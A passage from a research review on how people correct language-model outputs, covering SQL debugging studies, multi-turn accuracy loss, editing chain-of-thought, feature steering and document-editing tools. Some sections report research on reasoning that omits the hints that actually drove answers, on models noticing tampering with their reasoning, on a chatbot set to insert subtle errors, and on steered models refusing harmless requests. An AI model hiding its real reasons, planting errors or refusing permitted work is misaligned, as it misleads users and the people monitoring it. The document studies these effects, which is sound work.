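With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user pastes in a query and says what seems wrong, and the model can rewrite any part of it. There is no menu of readings or fixed set of corrections, so this approach avoids the main limit of DIY's menus. Today's models also write far better SQL than the parsers behind MISP, the system whose dialog most of Ning and colleagues' participants ranked last. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* that people fixed many more queries with ChatGPT than without it, but far fewer than the model fixed when the researchers gave it the same queries directly.

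### Sixteen people and four faulty queries

Eight of the 16 participants had used SQL for less than a year, four for one to six years, and four for longer. In a 90-minute session, each person attempted up to four tasks. They could use ChatGPT and web search for three tasks, but only web search for the other. Sullivan and colleagues varied which task participants did without ChatGPT and limited each attempt to 20 minutes.

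Every task included a description of the intended result and a query that ran without errors but returned something else. Two tasks involved conditions that had to hold in every case. In one, the query was supposed to find customers who had only ever visited petrol stations that stocked their preferred product, but it returned anyone who had made at least one such visit. The other two tasks used recursion, in which a query repeatedly extends its own earlier result, in this case month by month. In one of these, the query was supposed to find customers whose consumption had grown over at least three consecutive months. It compared each month with the first month of the run instead of the previous one, so it counted 100, 150 and 120 as growth.

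| Outcome | With ChatGPT and web search | With web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a correct query | 23 | 1 |
| Finished with a wrong query | 9 | 4 |
| Ran out of time | 8 | 6 |
| Gave up | 3 | 5 |
| All attempts | 43 | 16 |

Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because participants had three tasks with the chatbot and only one without. Even so, a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent gives a probability of about one in a thousand that a difference as large as that between 23 in 43 and 1 in 16 would arise by chance.

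Participants understood less than their finished queries suggest. When asked after chatbot tasks about what they had been working on, they gave 24 answers, of which only 14 were right. They gave only four answers after the other tasks, too few for a comparison. Their median rating of trust in ChatGPT's responses was 6 out of 7, although nine of the 32 queries they finished with its help were wrong.

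### Why people scored below the model alone

Sullivan and colleagues also tested the models without a person. They put the task description and the faulty query into one prompt and ran it ten times per task. In a separate test, they asked the models to write the query from the description alone. The figures are the share of runs that returned the same rows as the reference query:

| Task | GPT-5.4 repairing | GPT-5.4 repairing, with schema | GPT-5.5 repairing | GPT-5.4 writing from scratch, with schema |
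|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations all stock the preferred product | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Stations stock only products the customer has bought | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Three months of growth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Bonus points over consecutive months | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 97.5% when it was given the description and the query, while people using ChatGPT got 53% of their attempts right. Thirteen of the 16 participants used GPT-5.4 and the last three used GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's failure on the bonus points task can explain at most three of the 20 unsuccessful attempts.

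The 20-minute limit explains much of the gap, since 11 of those 20 attempts were unfinished. But the limit mattered only because people spent an average of 4.4 minutes per task using the chatbot, less than a third of their time, and most of the rest trying to work out what the task and the query meant.

In 41% of the 136 prompts that Sullivan and colleagues analysed, participants asked for help with understanding. One, for example, wanted to know what a query did and told ChatGPT not to change anything. In another 33%, they asked for a limited step, such as checking their own theory about the bug. They left the diagnosis or the fix to ChatGPT in only 26%. Undergraduates mostly asked for explanations, while graduate students were the most likely to delegate.

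People also left out information that the model needed. Sixty prompts contained or referred to SQL, but participants had given ChatGPT the text of the task description in only 24 of those cases, either in the prompt or earlier in the chat. Without the description, the model often can't tell that a query is wrong. The petrol station query correctly finds customers who made at least one suitable visit, and only the description shows that it should cover every visit. Some participants may have put the requirement in their own words, which the researchers did not count. Leaving out the schema probably did little harm, since GPT-5.4 did worse with the schema than without it.

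Some of these omissions were deliberate. In seven prompts, participants told ChatGPT not to give the answer. One of these prompts asked for "just a small hint" and included only a fragment of the query. Another participant left out the task description because it might "influence how it interprets the query". Several participants said they wanted to learn, or to stay responsible for the solution. Sullivan and colleagues point out that others, especially beginners, may not have known what the model needed.

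In many cases people never asked the model for a corrected query, and the paper doesn't report how often someone received a correct fix and then rejected or broke it. The gap between 53% and 97.5% is therefore not evidence that people spoiled the model's correct answers. A lower score may be acceptable for a student who wants to learn SQL, but an analyst who needs a correct result quickly would have done better to paste in the description and the query and ask for a fix.

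### Judging a fix before finding the fault

In eight cases, ChatGPT proposed a fix before the participant had developed one. The participant then evaluated the proposal and either adopted or changed it, which reverses the usual order of repairing a query and then checking it. Sullivan and colleagues see this evaluation as a way for people to keep responsibility for the result. The reversed order could also make checking harder, because someone who hasn't worked out what is wrong has less to compare the proposal with. The paper doesn't report how accurate these eight attempts were, so it can't show whether this happened.

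Participants could check a proposal without trusting the model. Thirteen of the 16 traced a candidate query clause by clause, and 13 ran one and looked at the output. One built a small set of invented data to see what the faulty query did with it, and two others said they would have done the same with more time. A single invented customer with consumption of 100, 150 and 120 is enough to expose the error in the growth query, whoever wrote it.

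### Faster answers without better ones

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, SQL users with a GPT-4o tool worked faster than those who wrote their own queries, but they scored 18 points lower. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each method and gave everyone the same 12 questions, with hints that named the relevant columns and operations.

With so few people, the 18-point difference is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the tool to 2 points better. The tool timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions, and excluding that session shrinks the gap to 14 points. The researchers replaced the accuracy figures in their first version because they couldn't trace them to graded answers, and regrading reversed the comparison. The current figures come with data and code to reproduce them. They provide no evidence that the tool made people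 more accurate, but they don't establish that it made them less accurate. People using the tool were faster, so the two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. At least half of the wrong answers in each group were, like this one, plausible results from a query that ran normally. Among people whose spoken comments the researchers could analyse, a positive remark during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer with either method.

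The tool didn't save the model's first query, so the study can't show whether people failed to fix wrong SQL or broke correct SQL. The study also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, and paid participants the same amount regardless of accuracy.

These results may not conflict with Sullivan and colleagues', because people in that study almost always failed without the chatbot and so had plenty of room to improve. Here, people working alone got nearly two-thirds of the questions right, and the available model was weaker.

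### Why early mistakes persist in a chat

When a user corrects a value in a chat, the old value stays in the conversation, whereas a new menu selection replaces it. A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Suppose the shop manager starts with "how are sales going?" and the model interprets this as a request for monthly totals. She then adds that she means New York, that she means the city, and that she wants only the first quarter. The model may apply all three corrections and still split the result by month, giving her 200 for January and 300 for March instead of the 500 she wanted. The monthly split remains because none of her messages contradicted it.

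Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much accuracy models lose when a request arrives in pieces. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including database questions from Spider, and divided each into short statements. The first statement gave the general aim, and each of the others added one detail. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one statement per message. As a control, the researchers also put all the statements into a single message to check that the rewording hadn't lost any information. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

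The database results for four of the stronger models were:

| Model | Original request | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.9% | 81.5% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 92.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% |

Across all models and tasks, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models could still do well in a good run, since their best-case scores fell by only 16%. Consistency changed most, as the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

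Laban and colleagues trace much of this to models answering too early. In the programming and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. With database questions, they usually attempted an answer immediately. Later replies built on the earlier ones and grew longer, and the models gave too little weight to details from the middle of the conversation.

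Restating the details helps, but it works better in a new chat. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. With the same statements in a new chat, the average was 90.9%. Laban and colleagues therefore advise people whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new chat. The user should read the summary first, because it could contain one of the model's own guesses.

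The simulated user differed from a real one in ways that could have made the results better or worse. It was designed to reveal the next detail, not to point out mistakes, whereas a person who saw an unwanted monthly breakdown would probably object. But it also never misremembered or forgot a requirement, which is why Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go worse.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its later failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Some of the corrections may come from the second attempt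 itself, although a smaller test with one model found a benefit beyond that of rerunning the model. For database tasks, the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points and could be due to chance. Earlier replies can evidently cause errors, but they also contain useful work, and Li and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing which to remove.

### Newer models lose less

Li and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with more recent models. When requests arrived in pieces, average scores (out of 100) fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Database questions were still among the tasks with the larger losses. The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%.

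These tests mostly concern users who add details, whereas repair also involves changing something already said. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated the two. They built conversations that always ended with the same request as a question from an existing test collection, so they could grade the final answer in the usual way. GPT-5.5's results on 100 BIRD questions were:

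| What happened during the conversation | Correct final queries |
|---|---|
| The user made the full request at once | 80 |
| The user added details twice | 76 |
| The user changed details twice | 77 |
| The user moved on to a related request twice | 65 |
| All of these, twice each | 71 |

Of these changes, changing a detail is most like an ordinary correction. It lowered the score by only three questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. If the manager says "the city, not the state", a current model will usually get it right. Moving from one request to another was harder, because the model had to keep some of the earlier details and drop others. Restating the complete current request in every message raised that score from 65 to 75, still short of 80. Other models varied widely. With all three kinds of change, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost three points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 23.

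### What better models leave to the user

Users may soon have fewer repairs to make, though not necessarily none. GPT-5.4 fixed complex queries that almost everyone working without a chatbot failed to fix, and training can reduce the performance lost in long conversations. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small models learn from their own answers to requests given in full in a single message. This brought the models' performance in conversation to between 92% and 100% of their single-message level. If larger models respond in the same way, the advice to start a new chat may soon be unnecessary.

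But a model can repair a query only if it knows what the query should do. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the losses in conversation come from a failure to convey what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. Sullivan and colleagues' bonus points task fits that view. GPT-5.5 failed all ten runs, apparently because it restarted the count after a gap in a customer's monthly records and the reference query did not. GPT-5.5's reading of the description is defensible, and a more capable model would be no better able to tell which reading the researchers meant. On the two recursive tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always repaired the faulty queries but almost never matched the reference when it wrote its own, probably because it could tell from the faulty query which reading to use.

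Better models therefore seem likely to take over most of the work of fixing SQL, while the user still has to say what the answer should mean. Someone also has to verify the result, but relying on users for this is harder to justify, because the people in both user studies accepted many wrong queries even though they knew at least some SQL. The shop manager, who knows no SQL, can ask ChatGPT to explain its corrected query in plain English, but that explanation also comes from a language model, so it lacks the guarantee that SQLucid's fixed rules provide.

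## Editing a model's written reasoning or its internal features

In a chat, the user can only tell the model what went wrong and hope it applies the correction properly. Two other controls let people edit the model's chain of thought or raise and lower patterns in its internal activity. Both depend on whether what the user adjusts produces the answer. SQLucid's fixed rules tied its explanation to the query, but nothing similar ties a chain of thought to the answer that follows it. Internal activity does produce the answer, but changing one pattern can affect much more than the user intended.

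### Reasoning as an editable tree

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets users edit a model's reasoning before it answers. Hippo uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-4o sorts this text into a tree of topics and subtopics. For a question about where to travel in the spring, one branch might cover beaches and another costs. The user can rewrite, delete, add or regenerate any part of the tree. GPT-4o also flags points that depend on something only the user knows, such as their budget, and Hippo stops there to ask. Hippo then puts the edited text where the model's own reasoning would go, and DeepSeek-R1 uses it to write the answer.

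Sixteen people compared Hippo with a plain version that showed the reasoning as editable text. They asked for advice on dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the reasoning 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain version. They rated their awareness of its assumptions 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the plain version. Their satisfaction with the final answers did not differ significantly. Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but people rarely edited the tree unprompted. With the plain version, only four typed in experiences or opinions of their own, and one of the others said "I don't know where to start".

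The study doesn't show whether the edits worked, because the dilemmas had no right answers and Pang and colleagues didn't systematically test how the model responded to edits. One participant told Hippo that a friend tended to "gaslight", and the answer included advice for that situation. The model evidently used this information, but it might have done the same with an ordinary chat message. Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o matches them by meaning, and Pang and colleagues warn that these matches don't indicate what caused the sentence.

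### Finding the faulty step

Users have to find a faulty step before they can correct it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout helps people find errors. They randomly assigned 125 students to four formats, and each student checked ten solutions to school maths problems. If a solution was wrong, the student had to name the faulty step.

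| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance. The interactive formats also added colour coding and a summary of the problem, so the study can't show which feature helped.

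Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than students scored with any of the formats. The second column is therefore stronger evidence. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often people reject correct reasoning. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, probably because of a copying mistake, but the separate comparisons with plain text still favour the interactive formats.

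These solutions had four to seven steps, but real reasoning can have more than a hundred. Experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) complained about its length, repetition and sudden jumps. The paper's tool, ReasonDiag, checks factual claims against web sources, uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from earlier ones, and then draws a diagram of how errors spread. In interviews, 16 people found it helpful, but users must correct the errors themselves.

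Many people can't access a model's original reasoning, because products such as ChatGPT often summarise it or hide parts of it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, also faced technical barriers to editing the reasoning of commercial models, some of which check whether it has been altered. When they put the edited reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

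### How to test whether the reasoning matters

A simple test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) either cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately, or planted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

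In one of their problems, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. In this case, editing the written reasoning clearly affected the answer. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The effect of written reasoning on the model's answers varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of science questions, it changed fewer than 10% of answers. The model scored 96% on the easiest set with or without reasoning, so it had little need for the written steps. Larger models also gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. This could limit repair, because a more capable model may depend less on the text that the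 user can edit.

Another test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option A. If the model chooses A only with the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

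Suppose the shop manager pastes in her orders and an old email that lists New York sales as 650. The model might take 650 from the email and write a calculation that leads to it. She could correct every line of that calculation without fixing the source of the mistake.

Han and colleagues ran a larger version of the planted-mistake test on 12 open models. They wrote flawed arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 problems and inserted them at the start of each model's reasoning. A result counted as faithful only if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model explained any later change of position. 49.7% of results were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as "silent corrections", in which the model's final answer contradicts its reasoning without explanation. For programming problems, 24% of results were faithful, compared with 70% for legal questions.

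Training also seems to affect faithfulness. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained on worked examples with versions that had also been through reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers. The extra training lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other.

But these tests insert mistakes, and overriding a mistake is useful. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sometimes gave correct final answers after corrupted reasoning, even when the researchers removed the original question or told the model to rely on the reasoning. The same ability could keep a wrong answer in place after a user corrects the reasoning, so researchers need to test corrections separately.

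Users of commercial models have little information about how faithful the models' written reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### A corrected step and an unchanged answer

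Suppose the model answers the manager's question about first-quarter sales without writing SQL, and its reasoning reads:

1. "New York" means the state.
2. Orders 1, 2 and 3 qualify.
3. Their total is 200 + 150 + 300 = 650.

The manager changes "state" to "city" in step 1 and asks for the answer again. Steps 2 and 3 still include the Buffalo order and give 650, so the model can repeat that number. If she had changed the filter in a SQL query, the database would have selected the orders again and returned 500.

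*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which an AI agent had to work out whether files were locked before acting on them. After the agent finished its reasoning, the researchers edited the text to change a file's status from locked to unlocked. One edited text listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)" but still contained the conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent left alpha.log where it was.

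None of these edits made either of the two small models move the file, so a user would have seen no effect from the correction. Internally, though, a measure of how strongly one model treated the file as locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, which was still on the "locked" side.

An interface could avoid this problem by deleting everything after the edited step and having the model continue from there. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) edited reasoning this way in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using puzzles that required a chain of two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. After they replaced one intermediate result, a small model reached the answer implied by the edit in 88.2% of cases, and an even smaller model did so in 67.6%. These puzzles favour the method because they can hardly be solved without the intermediate steps, so deleting the later text may explain only part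 of the difference from the locked files.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced the model's internal activity at that step without changing the text. This redirected the larger model's answer in only 76.9% of cases, and they conclude that text edits overstate how faithful the reasoning is. That matters to someone who reads the reasoning to monitor a model, but the result of editing the text is more relevant to a user who wants a corrected answer.

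Continuing from the edit can cause side effects, as it did with MISP, because the model rewrites every later step and may change some that were right. Late edits may also have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which steps stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning.

### How often the answer follows the correction

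In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested corrections as well as planted errors. They chose tasks in which the intermediate steps fully determine the answer, so every edit has one right result. In one task, a model marks the items on a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In a published example, the model awarded 6 points although it had marked only four items true. (The paper miscounts these as supporting a 6.) When the researchers supplied a corrected rubric with two true items, the model changed the grade to 2.

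Other corrections were less successful. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models in the study, with corrections and planted errors combined:

| Task | What the researchers edited | Answer matched the original steps | Answer matched the edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Rubric items | 85% | 86% |
| Check a factual claim | Answers to smaller questions | 85% | 60% |
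| Check a statement about a table | A formal query | 57% | 71% |
| Predict what a program returns | Values of variables | 66% | 27% |

The last row probably reflects a shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. Starting from 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the answer is 8. If someone changes the intermediate value to 7, the answer should become 14, but a model that goes back to the program will still output 8. Somov and colleagues suggest that more capable models take this shortcut because they can work out the answer without the written steps. The chemistry rubric doesn't allow it, since the model has to count the items to determine the grade.

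In most comparisons, models followed planted errors more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt a right answer than to repair a wrong one. But the comparison isn't quite even, because they tested corrections only on problems where the model had made a mistake, which were probably harder.

When a model ignores corrections, it lowers r in the accuracy formula from the first section, the chance of fixing an error once the user has noticed it. If the answer follows only 60% of edits, as in the fact-checking task, r is about 0.6 even for a user who always finds and corrects the faulty step.

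Firmer instructions, such as telling the model to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth, didn't reliably help. Passing the steps to an ordinary program worked much better. For example, the model still filled in the rubric, but a program counted the items and returned the grade. In most cases this almost eliminated the loss of consistency after an edit. SQL works similarly, in that the database calculates the answer instead of the model.

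But a program follows the steps even when they are wrong. Using the program lowered average accuracy before any correction from 49% to 28% on statements about tables and from 40% to 30% on program outputs. Some of the smaller models also had trouble passing the steps on in the right format. The arrangement makes sense only if someone will check the steps, because the model can no longer avoid an error by ignoring a bad step.

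### When editing reasoning is still worthwhile

Editing a model's reasoning can improve its answers even if that reasoning doesn't fully describe how the model works. *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes an interface in which users remove faulty branches of a model's reasoning and add their own premises, and reports accuracy gains of up to 24 percentage points over versions without user input. This fits the results above, where in most tests the answer followed the edit at least some of the time. But 24 points was the largest gain, and a user who adds a correct premise may be giving the model part of the solution.

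Users can't easily tell which edits to a model's reasoning will affect its answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that makes a model forget the content of one step and then checks whether its answer changes. The steps that mattered most to the answer were not ones people found plausible as explanations. A user who corrects the most convincing sentence may therefore be editing a step that has little effect on the answer.

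*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models were only slightly able to detect that someone had altered their reasoning and struggled to identify how. They are therefore unlikely to warn anyone about a change, but they are also less likely to ignore corrections because they detect tampering.

An interface could run the test for the user by generating several answers from the original step and several from the corrected one, then showing whether the two sets differ by more than chance. If they don't, the user should put the correction in the request or have the model write code for the calculation. The manager who means the city would probably do better to say so in her question than to look for the sentence where the model assumed otherwise.

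### Turning internal features up and down

Feature steering avoids the written reasoning and changes the activity from which the model produces its words. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild such a list from a few patterns, or features, chosen from a large collection:

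**activity ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + …**

Each d is a fixed pattern and each a is its current strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is strongest and give it a label. They can then add more of the pattern while the model is writing:

**new activity = old activity + s × d**

The number s works like a slider, and a negative value turns the feature down. Some systems instead hold the feature's strength at a chosen value.

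Unlike Eviza's magnitude slider, a feature slider doesn't have a predictable effect, partly because features overlap. Take an invented model whose activity has just two numbers, currently (2, 1). Feature A is the pattern (0.6, 0.8), feature B is (1, 0), and the user raises A by 5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Amount of feature A | 2 | 7 |
| Amount of feature B | 2 | 5 |

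The amount of B, measured here by how far the activity points in B's direction, has more than doubled, although nobody edited B directly. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more features than there are numbers in the activity, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Later layers then process the altered activity in ways that are hard to predict.

When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a follow-up study on social biases. A short summary of that study, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, reports that the researchers tested 29 features and that steering sometimes affected more than its target. But one feature, for neutrality, reduced bias in nine social categories without harming text quality.

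A label can also mislead the user about what the slider will do. One feature in the study was labelled "gender bias awareness", based on the texts in which it is active. A user can't tell from that label whether raising the feature will make the model less biased, make it talk about bias more often, or do something else. The appendix to the study (Durmus et al., 2024) lists how the model completed a sentence about a nurse at different settings of the feature.

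*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found more serious side effects. Strengthening features connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse harmless requests more often and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the test questions, so over-caution doesn't obviously explain the lower scores. Users could turn the features down to limit the damage, but they would lose some of the intended effect, and they might not notice that the model had become worse at an unrelated task.

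Asking the model for the change is often the better option. On AxBench, a 2025 test of steering methods, prompting did better than every steering method, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the poor result for these features was partly unfair. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, steering came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of further training. But prompting had also beaten further training on AxBench, so coming close to LoRA doesn't make steering better than prompting.

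Steering also suits some corrections much better than others. It can make a model more cautious or more likely to mention a subject, and a slider may be convenient for qualities that are hard to put into words. The manager needs a more exact correction. Turning up a feature for New York City would probably make the model mention the city more often, but it wouldn't specify that the Buffalo order should be left out.

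*VERS* (2026) combines the two kinds of control. One component describes the model's internal state in words, and the researchers edit the description. Another component converts the original and edited descriptions back into patterns of activity, and VERS adds the difference between these patterns to the model's internal state. This could let people state a correction in a sentence instead of searching through thousands of labelled features.

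In one experiment, the researchers edited the description to influence whether the model's next paragraph would begin with doubt, as when it writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They kept the strength low because, at higher strengths, even control edits that added a random pattern of the same size made the model express less doubt. A user who turned the slider up that far could credit the new wording for a drop in doubt that a random edit would also have caused.

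## Accepting, rejecting and targeting edits in documents

When someone corrects a finished document, such as an email or a report, they edit the output directly, whereas when they edit a model's reasoning, the answer may not reflect the edit. But the two risks described in the first section remain. The model may change passages that nobody asked it to touch, or the correction may make other passages false.

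A chatbot typically answers an editing request by writing out the whole document again. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, surveyed 64 US office workers and found that most copied the parts they wanted into their own draft by hand, which requires comparing the two texts. Another 17% said they took the model's version whole, which means trusting that the model changed nothing they hadn't asked it to change.

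### Edits to accept or reject in InkSync

InkSync, a text editor built by Laban, Vig and colleagues, has the model return a list of small edits instead of a new document. Each edit contains a passage quoted exactly from the draft, a replacement, and a note of whether the replacement adds new information. If the quoted passage isn't in the draft, InkSync discards the edit. Otherwise it compares the passage with its replacement word by word and shows the difference in the document, with deleted words struck through in red and new words in green. The user then accepts or dismisses each edit.

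Ordinary code then replaces one passage with the other, so an accepted edit can't alter anything else. The edit can still appear in the wrong place if the quoted passage occurs twice, because InkSync normally offers it only at the first occurrence. But the user sees where the edit will go before accepting it.

Users can ask for edits in a chat, attach a request to a selected passage, or ask for several rewordings of a phrase. They can also switch on "markers", which check for typos or informal language in the background and suggest corrections.

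In the first study, 52 people edited emails from an invented travel agency. They had five minutes per email to make the tone professional and add recommendations for a particular customer. Each person tried three of six versions of the editor. These are the averages for five of them:

| Version | Typos and informal phrases left | Recommendations added | "Easy to integrate", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
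| Manual editing | 12.9 | 2.9 | – |
| Ordinary chat beside the document | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Chat with edits to accept or reject | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| All InkSync's editing features | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of accepting and rejecting edits, because both versions had a chat. People found the suggestions easier to integrate and changed the text faster when they could accept suggestions with a click. But the differences in typos and recommendations could be due to chance. The markers made the clearest difference to the number of typos, probably because they showed users where the mistakes were.

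### How many planted errors people caught

Displaying the differences between versions shows what an edit will change, but not whether the new text is true. The second study tested this with 35 people, using emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers chose these countries because US participants were unlikely to know them well. They alternated between the normal chat and one instructed to insert subtle factual errors.

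InkSync has three features for catching such errors. It warns the user when an edit contains new information, offers web searches for checking it, and keeps a record of the text that came from the model, so that someone can audit the finished document. For the warning, the model only has to check whether a claim was already in the draft, which is much easier than checking whether it is true. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, their labels matched the model's on 97.5%.

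| Average per participant | Without warnings or searches | With warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

People could see exactly which words each edit would insert, but with no other help they accepted about three-quarters of the errors. With warnings and searches, they still accepted more than half. (The paper's introduction reports that verification reduced accepted errors by 44%, but a fall from 2.3 to 1.7 is about 26%.) When participants also audited the finished emails, the share of errors either kept out or marked as incorrect rose to 73%.

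Participants seem to have done the task without warnings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Each verification also took an average of 44 seconds, which is manageable for an email but not for a long report with hundreds of new claims.

The main results don't include how many accurate edits people rejected, so the study estimates how often people catch a wrong edit but not f, the chance that they spoil something right. If the warnings simply made people suspicious of anything new, people would reject more errors but also more good suggestions.

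### Commands on selected text in DirectGPT

InkSync's chat lets the model choose where to make an edit, whereas *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose by selecting a word or passage and typing a command such as "synonym". The software sends the model the surrounding text with a blank where the selection was, and prompts it to rewrite only the selected part. The software then inserts the result into the blank, so the model can't change the unselected text.

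DirectGPT applies the edit immediately, highlights it and provides an undo button. It also turns each command into a button, so the user can click "synonym" and then another word. It guarantees that the rest of the document stays unchanged only when the user applies a command to a selection. Users can also drag an object into the command to refer to it, as in "draw a line from here to there", but the model may then change anything in the document.

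Twelve people who had used ChatGPT and had some programming experience edited literary text, code and simple drawings. They completed half of the 288 tasks with DirectGPT and half with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Measure | ChatGPT copy | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 117 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Commands per task | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per command | 20.0 | 5.8 |
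| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 35% | 8% |
| Participants' own rating of closeness to the target, out of 5 | 3.89 | 4.84 |

Masson and colleagues say people were 25% more successful with DirectGPT. That figure appears to come from the last row, and so from participants' own judgement. The time-limit result is firmer evidence that many people couldn't get what they wanted by chatting.

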